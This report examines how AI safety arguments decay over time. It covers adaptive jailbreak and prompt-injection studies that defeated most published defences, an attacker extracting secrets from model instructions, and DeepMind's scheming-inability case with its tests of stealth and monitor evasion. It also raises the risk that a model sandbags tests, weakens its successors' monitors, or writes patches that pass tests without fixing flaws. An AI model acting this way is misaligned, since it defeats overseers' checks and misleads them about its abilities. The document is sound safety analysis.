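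VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, compared with Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries that the ledger marks as "fixed", whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which a fix has since come out, even if the maintainers never replied. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and has an interest in the comparison.

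The backlog of unfixed flaws has roughly tripled by either count. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave earlier totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, which left about 1,500 unfixed. By November, about 4,460 flaws were unfixed by Anthropic's count and 4,870 by VulnCheck's.

Some of this backlog is less alarming than it looks. Many of the reports are recent, and maintainers need time to respond. Others may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. But false reports also take up time that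 maintainers could spend on real flaws.

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace. Its models can find possible flaws far faster than people can check, report and fix them, so defenders' ability to find flaws has grown much more than their ability to fix them. A head start like the one Project Glasswing was meant to provide helps only as far as defenders use the time to finish repairs. Mozilla's 271 fixes show that a well-staffed project can do this, but most of the 680 projects in Anthropic's count have far fewer people.

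The ledger also contains about 1,650 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the number mostly reflects repeat discoveries by Anthropic's models. VulnCheck suggests that flaws were left unfixed for so long that other people found them first. If so, the duplicates would be evidence of overlap between independent searches, and thus of depletion, but Anthropic's definition gives little support for that reading.

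AI might speed up the repairs too, but not every AI-written fix removes a flaw. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models from 2026 to repair six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix that preserved the program's behaviour. Some patches passed the tests without addressing the cause, and others changed how the program worked. Results may well be better with simpler flaws and newer models, and the researchers still see a use for AI when skilled engineers supervise it closely.

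So far, 2026 fits the turbulent half of the forecast, and there is little evidence yet about the equilibrium. A company that runs an email assistant can't base a ten-year safety claim on its software running out of flaws, because that depends on attackers' tools and other people's repairs. But the company controls how quickly it installs fixes. If it can show that it installs them within two days instead of 87, it can include that in its safety case without predicting what attackers will do, although a fix may still come too late.

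## AI safeguards against attackers who adapt

The email assistant also has a weakness that no software update removes. It reads text from strangers, and an attacker can put instructions for the assistant in that text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Developers use safeguards to stop models from helping with harmful requests. They may train the model to refuse, or add a filter that checks its inputs or outputs.

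The argument that attackers will run out of flaws to exploit is weaker for AI safeguards than for ordinary software, because people can word the same harmful request in countless ways, and blocking one wording often doesn't block the others.

### What a fixed test measures

Developers often test a safeguard by running a fixed set of known attacks against it and reporting the share that succeed. The people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat earlier systems and had never seen the new safeguard. The test therefore leaves out adaptive attackers, who observe how a defence responds and change their attacks accordingly.

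In the email assistant's safety case, the one in 10,000 chance that a hostile email succeeds is an average over the testers' emails. It predicts leaks only if real attackers choose their emails the same way the testers did. They have no reason to, and an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. If all 100 hostile emails in a year were copies of one that reliably works, the company would have 100 leaks that year, instead of the one per century that the average predicts.

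Before launch, the company would presumably train the assistant to resist the 20 test emails that worked. Suppose it then repeats the test with all 200,000 emails and none succeeds. The rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 67,000. But the rule applies only if future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones, and the assistant has also been trained on some of the test emails.

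Attackers who adapt make it harder for a reviewer to judge whether a safety conclusion holds under constant disturbance. Even if the same people send 100 hostile emails every year, the risk rises as they learn what works. A safety case that relies on a fixed test set depends on the assumption that attackers won't learn, which developers seldom write down.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

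In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested how well 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection withstand attackers who adapt (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers' automated attackers proposed attacks, observed how the defended system responded, scored the results and used the scores to write the next attempts. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

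The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to each one succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

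Filters did little better. The most resistant of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks. Another defence, MELON, relies on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. The search beat it 76% of the time without those details and 95% of the time with them, so keeping the design secret gave only a little protection.

Human attackers did even better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios. Together, the human participants succeeded in all of them. A developer therefore can't just replace the fixed test with an automated adaptive one and trust the result. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can show is that serious attempts to break a defence failed.

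Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. Their result shows that a well-equipped attacker gets through, but a safety case may only need to claim that most attackers will give up first. The researchers still recommend keeping filters as one part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

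### A smaller gap

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested seven of the same 12 defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 points.

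The size of this gap is uncertain. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. They drew those 40 from cases they knew to be vulnerable, which may account for part of the increase.

Three defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, including MELON, let through up to 50% of the adaptive attacks. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks on the same three defences had succeeded 71% to 96% of the time. The models, test cases and attackers all differed between the two sets of results. An adaptive success rate describes a particular attacker with a particular budget, so a stronger attacker next year may do better.

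He and colleagues also built a defence that trains a model to check whether each of its actions serves the user's request, however an email or web page is worded. None of their six adaptive attack methods succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, which is a good result for a defence of this kind. But all six methods are automated, and human attackers have beaten defences that withstood automated search.

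### A filter outside the model

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave an AI attacker much longer to work on each defence. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's instructions, and the attacker tried to extract them. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the responses.

After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly strong. But by round 277, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself had failed, and so had a screen for suspicious input. The attacker would get nothing, or a few harmless fragments, for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and then get most or all of the secrets at once. A developer who had stopped testing the most durable of these defences one round before it failed would have seen 2,760 attempts with no secret lost. Using the rule of three,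 they would have estimated the chance of losing one at below about 0.11% per attempt.

One defence, a simple program outside the model, held throughout by blocking any response that contained text from the secret instructions. It had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts. Because the program only compares responses with the secret text, its designers don't have to anticipate how an attacker will phrase a request, and an attacker's arguments don't affect whether it blocks a match.

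However, the perfect score is partly due to how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. They counted a leak only if the response contained the secret's exact text, which is also what the filter looks for. If the model had revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form, the response would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. They acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

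They also tested all the defences together except the output filter. In 5,000 attempts, the attacker got a few fragments of the instructions but no secret that the scoring could detect. So layers of imperfect defences can be much better than any one of them, though 5,000 attempts can't show how long they would last.

Deep and colleagues recommend not putting secrets in a model's instructions, since a model can't reveal information it never received. Removing the email assistant's ability to send anything outside the company follows the same principle.

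Jailbreaks are harder to block with a list. A company can list its access tokens, but not every sentence that would help somebody grow a dangerous virus. The filter has to classify text by its meaning, so developers use another AI model for the job, and attackers can try to fool that model too.

### Evidence that jailbreaks are getting harder

Even so, some safeguards against jailbreaks have improved a great deal. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which records how long the Institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. In tests of biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours, about forty times as long, for another released six months later. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

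The Institute has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

The Institute attributes the improvement to work that companies did to strengthen their safeguards. They trained models specifically to handle harmful requests, added systems that monitor conversations as they happen, and put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. The improvement did not come from models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

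That work has gone mostly into a few areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in the Institute's testing, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, have improved much less. Users can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies on other people's computers.

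A company that cites the fortyfold improvement in a safety case therefore has to show that the improvement applies to its own model and to the harm in question. Davies describes the time an attack takes as a "pretty rough metric". He also says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he expects other dedicated attackers to do the same.

Results from 2026 mostly fit this picture. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method that had succeeded against some of the strongest defences in use, including Anthropic's. According to The Decoder, the Institute's researchers later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. Six hours is still less than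 a working day, but it is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, so strong safeguards may be spreading to other areas.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, has started to measure how much money an attack costs. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models in July 2026 and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Better-funded attackers may still get through. According to OpenAI documentation cited in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 Sol's launch.

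The older figures measure difficulty in expert hours, which works well only while attacks require experts. Once a program can do the searching, as in the automated method from February, attackers are limited by their computing budget and by how many attempts the developer allows before closing the account.

### Effort, attackers and spread

Suppose a company can show that its new safeguard makes jailbreaks forty times as much work. It may want to conclude that there will be less misuse, but that depends on two further quantities, the number of attackers and how far each successful attack spreads before the company blocks it. If every attacker spends the same number of hours on the search, then

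harmful uses per year = attackers × hours each ÷ hours per new attack × uses of each attack.

In the following example, each attacker spends 20 hours a year.

| Situation | Attackers | Hours per new attack | New attacks per year | Uses of each attack | Harmful uses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard | 10 | 0.5 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| New safeguard | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| New safeguard, more attackers | 100 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
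| New safeguard, more attackers who share their attacks | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Each attack takes forty times as much effort in the last row as in the first, yet there are two and a half times as many harmful uses. The company's test would give the same result for all three rows with the new safeguard. The new safeguard is still an improvement, since the old one would have allowed 40,000 harmful uses under the conditions in the last row. But a claim that misuse will fall also needs a premise about attackers, and the assumption that conditions will grow calmer can be part of that premise.

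The three quantities also affect each other. A system that is harder to attack may deter casual attackers, so the benefit could be larger than an estimate based on effort alone. On the other hand, attackers have more reason to share an attack that took 20 hours to develop than one that anybody can come up with quickly.

The Institute's fortyfold figure reflects both the effort of inventing an attack and how far existing attacks have spread. Its experts broke the first model in 10 minutes because they could use a public attack, which someone else may have spent many hours inventing. No public attack worked on the second model, so they had to invent one. If they had published it and the developer had done nothing, the next attacker might have needed only minutes.

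How far an attack spreads depends partly on how fast the developer reacts. Suppose one person posts a working jailbreak and the number of people using it doubles every day. If the developer blocks it after three days, eight people have it, compared with about a thousand after ten days. A developer who monitors use and responds quickly can reduce misuse considerably without making the first attack any harder. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't change the copies that people have downloaded.

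A safety case against misuse needs evidence about all three quantities, but red-team tests usually measure only the effort. Developers can estimate the number of attackers from blocked requests and closed accounts, but they will miss attackers who succeed undetected.

The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can create an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available to criminals. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, and a safeguard can provide this time even if somebody eventually breaks it.

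### Anthropic's release pause

Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. Four months later, its developer, Anthropic, paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for harmful use, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause delayed some launches. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei says the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

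*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim of the pause as ensuring that safety measures keep pace with development. Anthropic also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values.

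Anthropic has made release depend on the quality of its filters, so it does not assume that attackers will lose interest or that an older filter will be good enough for a more capable model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. If the Institute is right that better safeguards come from targeted investment, these staff moves may matter more than the pause itself.

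Anthropic still sets the standard and decides when its filters meet it, although CyberScoop reports that the company has given outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. The pause also covers only Anthropic's new models. An attacker who wants help with a crime can choose any model that is capable enough, and will probably start with the easiest one to jailbreak.

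## Capability growth after the evaluation

A developer making an inability argument identifies an ability that the harm requires, tests the model for it, and concludes that deployment is safe because the model failed the test. The argument is attractive because it holds even if the model has bad intentions or an attacker fully controls it.

A safety argument in which the developer leaves a margin for capability growth doesn't assume that conditions will grow calmer after deployment, but it does assume that capabilities will stay within that margin. AI capabilities have been growing fast.

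### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent three months looking for weaknesses in the argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

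DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Basic situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, using them, and seeking out more. DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which would be enough to rule out such harm.

Later models may gain stealth and awareness together, so the current lack of both may not provide two independent layers of protection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both is 1% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 10% if the same improvements in planning and reasoning produce both.

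DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something forbidden and cover its tracks, and in another it has to word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. The reviewers consider these two the most informative, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. A third tests whether a model can sway a person's decision unnoticed. Current models managed this 35% to 56% of the time, but the reviewers think the test measures persuasion more than stealth. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

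The reviewers also see strengths in the argument. Its claim is clear and avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are good. The tests are thoughtful, and DeepMind made them public and was unusually open about how the argument works and where it might fail. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities these tests measure, but only weak support for the conclusion that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

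They doubt the first step more. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had hidden anything. If a model with access to the right system can do severe damage without exceptional stealth, the margin is smaller than DeepMind assumed, and further progress will use it up sooner.

### The reviewers' concern about duration

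DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers call this boundary informal because DeepMind did not tie it to anything measurable.

Their more basic concern is that DeepMind is trying to build many of the abilities its safety argument assumes are absent. An agent that understands its situation can do more useful work by itself. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, which customers also want. Deception requires a sense of what other people know and believe, and so does good conversation.

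Repeating the same tests every few months would help, but only until the model is stealthy enough to hide its stealth from them, for instance by failing on purpose. The reviewers conclude that such tests are reliable only for a limited time, and that DeepMind gives no reason to think they are still reliable now.

DeepMind explained what its main claim meant before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. DeepMind had listed several of the weaknesses itself, including that better software around the model could later bring out abilities the tests had missed. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the argument to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research. A vague end date would matter less for exploratory research, but for a deployment decision the reviewers want measurable conditions under which the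 claim lapses.

### Four ways the evidence ages

A model's capabilities can grow after its evaluation, most obviously when the developer updates it, which can happen without a new product name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on two simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that no model had got through the second network until AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts.

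Users can also get more out of a model that hasn't changed. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind mostly tested the model alone, whereas a deployed agent may have tools, retrieved documents and memory that lasts between sessions. These can give the model information about its situation that it couldn't have worked out in a single test.

Sometimes better prompting is enough to get more capability out of a model after an evaluation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking Mythos Preview to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model first reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a good deal of prompting. After a few more similar messages and several days of work, the model found an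 attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't improve the attack.

Evaluators are also learning to draw out more ability, partly by letting models work for longer. They usually cap the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model may process per task. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), extra tokens rarely changed the results until late 2025, because models got stuck early. Newer models recover from their mistakes and keep going. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly two hours to 14. If a score was still rising when the tokens ran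 out, it is only a lower limit on ability. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget.

A safety argument can also weaken because outsiders become more capable. A company may argue that few attackers have the skill to break into its email assistant, which is an inability argument about people. That argument weakens as attackers get better models, even if the assistant never changes. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

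### How fast capabilities are growing

To measure growth in hacking ability, AISI gives each model a set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It uses these times and each model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models over time.

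In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any single model is left out. But the test is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for abilities relevant to AI research. The paper comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

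Other measurements show a similar trend. AISI used METR's data on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. Lyptus used METR's method, so any flaw in it would affect both estimates. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

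A safety margin can disappear much sooner than planned. For example, a harm might require a time horizon of eight hours, while a developer's best model has a horizon of one hour when tested with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

| Assumption | Time until a new model reaches eight hours |
|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 8 months | 24 months |
| The horizon doubles every 4.7 months | 14 months |
| It doubles every 4.7 months, and a larger token budget multiplies it by seven | 4 weeks |

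The last row uses the sevenfold increase that AISI measured for the best models. A user can get this increase from the same model by paying for more tokens. AISI's figures are for hacking, and stealth may grow faster or slower.

The doubling time may not stay constant either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR estimated that this research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because when researchers become more productive, a company has reason to give them more computing power, which also speeds up progress. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence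 METR found most informative. On either account, a developer that extrapolates last year's growth may be underestimating next year's.

### Limits stated in training compute

A developer or regulator could avoid testing every model by setting a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The reasoning is that a model below the limit is too weak to be dangerous. Compute is also easier to verify than ability.

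Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put models on a common scale of capability and used data on their training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If 10²⁶ operations are just enough for some dangerous ability today, then at that rate 1.7 × 10²⁵ will be enough in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A compute limit meant to track that ability would have to halve every 4.6 months.

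Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A forum user argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. That makes the problem less immediate, but at a sixfold gain per year the delay is short.

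OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit handles new algorithms better, because improvements in pretraining lower the loss. But Kaplan objects that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. Testing the model's abilities directly would catch this if the evaluators could elicit them.

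### What surviving expert review proves

Cryptographers rarely prove outright that a scheme is secure. They publish it, invite experts to attack it, and trust it more the longer it survives. This is an inability argument because it relies on the experts' failure to break the scheme, so it becomes weaker when better attackers appear.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had since found a serious weakness in the scheme in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with Mythos Preview was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

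Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could use it for an attack, but they had left open whether HAWK had one that could be found. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought.

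Suppose a new scheme has a 50% chance of containing a serious weakness, and experts review it for two years without finding one. If they would find such a weakness 80% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to 17%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. The review is therefore good evidence against weaknesses the experts are likely to find, but little evidence against the rest. Human reviewers can also find weaknesses late. Anthropic recalls that another candidate, SIKE, proved breakable in an hour on a laptop.

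### When growth makes systems safer

The same discovery shows how growing capabilities can help. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), who writes for the security company Entrust, argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the review process worked as intended. If AI had found the flaw ten years later, with HAWK built into browsers and bank cards, the same 60 hours of work could have helped criminals.

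It matters who gets a new ability first. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, defenders with early access have about that long before the ability is available to everyone. Poireault reported that Moody's put the median time to patch an exploited flaw at 87 days. A four-month head start would therefore be enough for many organisations if somebody finds the flaw and writes the fix within the first few weeks.

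Checking the results takes time too. Mythos Preview needed a week for its attack on the weakened version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key.

More capable models can also improve safety testing. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for security mistakes. But Barrett and colleagues warn of a circular dependence if a developer uses AI to build the monitors and tests later used on that AI's successors. A misaligned model could loosen a scoring threshold or leave a blind spot in a monitor, and a more capable model could exploit it months later. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate today and rising. Such tampering is harder to check for than a broken signature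 scheme, because a weakened test and a harmless model can produce the same passing score.

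## How deployment changes the conditions it was judged under

Launching an AI product changes some of the conditions it was judged under. Customers change their habits, attackers take an interest, and the system's output ends up in the data it later reads. Unlike the growth of AI capabilities, these changes happen only because of the launch, so tests beforehand can't measure them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

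Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default on a loan. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

Companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining, but the new model shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this chase ends. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and D(θ) for the data that result when the company uses that model. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Each retraining follows the rule

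θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

Three constants determine whether the sequence is sure to settle:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the world reacts. If the parameters of two models differ by Δ, their data differ by at most εΔ. (The difference between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the examples in one set to turn it into the other.)
- The smoothness, β, limits how strongly training reacts. The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
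- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. The loss has to be shaped like a bowl, and a larger γ means a steeper bowl.

If two models differ by Δ, the data that result from deploying them differ by at most εΔ, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεΔ. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βεΔ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below one, the differences shrink toward zero, and retraining converges on a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

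For example, a bank's model might predict the same default rate, θ, for all borrowers. Its loss is the squared error, so β equals γ and the ratio is ε. One percent of borrowers would default even if the predicted risk were zero, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε percentage points to the default rate because the bank charges higher interest. The actual default rate is then 1% + εθ, and the next model predicts that rate.

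| Retraining round | Predicted default rate, ratio 0.5 | Predicted default rate, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.50% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.97% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 32.2% |

The theorem guarantees only the result in the middle column. It doesn't cover ratios of one or more, where the loop may still settle, for instance because the law caps interest rates. Perdomo and colleagues use an example much like the last column to prove that the condition can't be relaxed in general.

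Even a loop that settles may settle at a bad outcome. At a ratio of 0.5, the bank's final model is accurate, but its own predictions caused half of the defaults it predicts. At 0.9, the default rate would settle at 10%.

The theorem also assumes that the world reacts to a given model in the same way whenever the company deploys it. Attackers who learn from experience violate this assumption, which is a form of stationarity. If the bank's underlying default rate rose by 0.1 points per round, the total rate would eventually rise by 0.2 points per round, even at a ratio of 0.5.

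The theorem's condition is also hard to meet. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of credit lines they have open, to get a better score. Of the sensitivities they tried, only 0.01 met it. The loss functions of large neural networks generally lack the required bowl shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) tries to get around this by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

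### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers had found a similar condition decades earlier. The thermostat's guarantee assumed that heat came from outside the system, but the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, covers two stable systems that feed their outputs to each other. A system's gain here is the largest factor by which it can amplify its input. If the two gains multiply to less than one, the whole loop is stable, so a limited disturbance from outside has a limited effect. In retraining, a change in the model changes the data with a gain of ε, and training on that data changes the model again with a gain of β/γ.

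If the product of the gains is r, a disturbance of size 1 can grow to at most 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below one. Suppose 100 hostile emails a year would reach the email assistant regardless, and each hostile email attracts r more the following year because some attackers profit and others copy them. The total levels off at 200 a year if r is 0.5 and at 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1.2, the total grows until attackers run out of time or money. Slightly underestimating r causes the largest error in the predicted total when r is close to one. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 22 emails to the yearly total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1,000.

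The theorem does not depend on whether a reaction reinforces or opposes the change that caused it. In a later survey, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) mention self-negating predictions as well as self-fulfilling ones. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam may send drivers down another road. If each predicted minute of delay removes half a minute of actual delay, the forecasts settle below their starting point. If it removes 1.2 minutes, drivers overreact, and the jam swings back and forth between the two roads even though each reaction opposes the predicted delay.

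### Attackers and website owners respond

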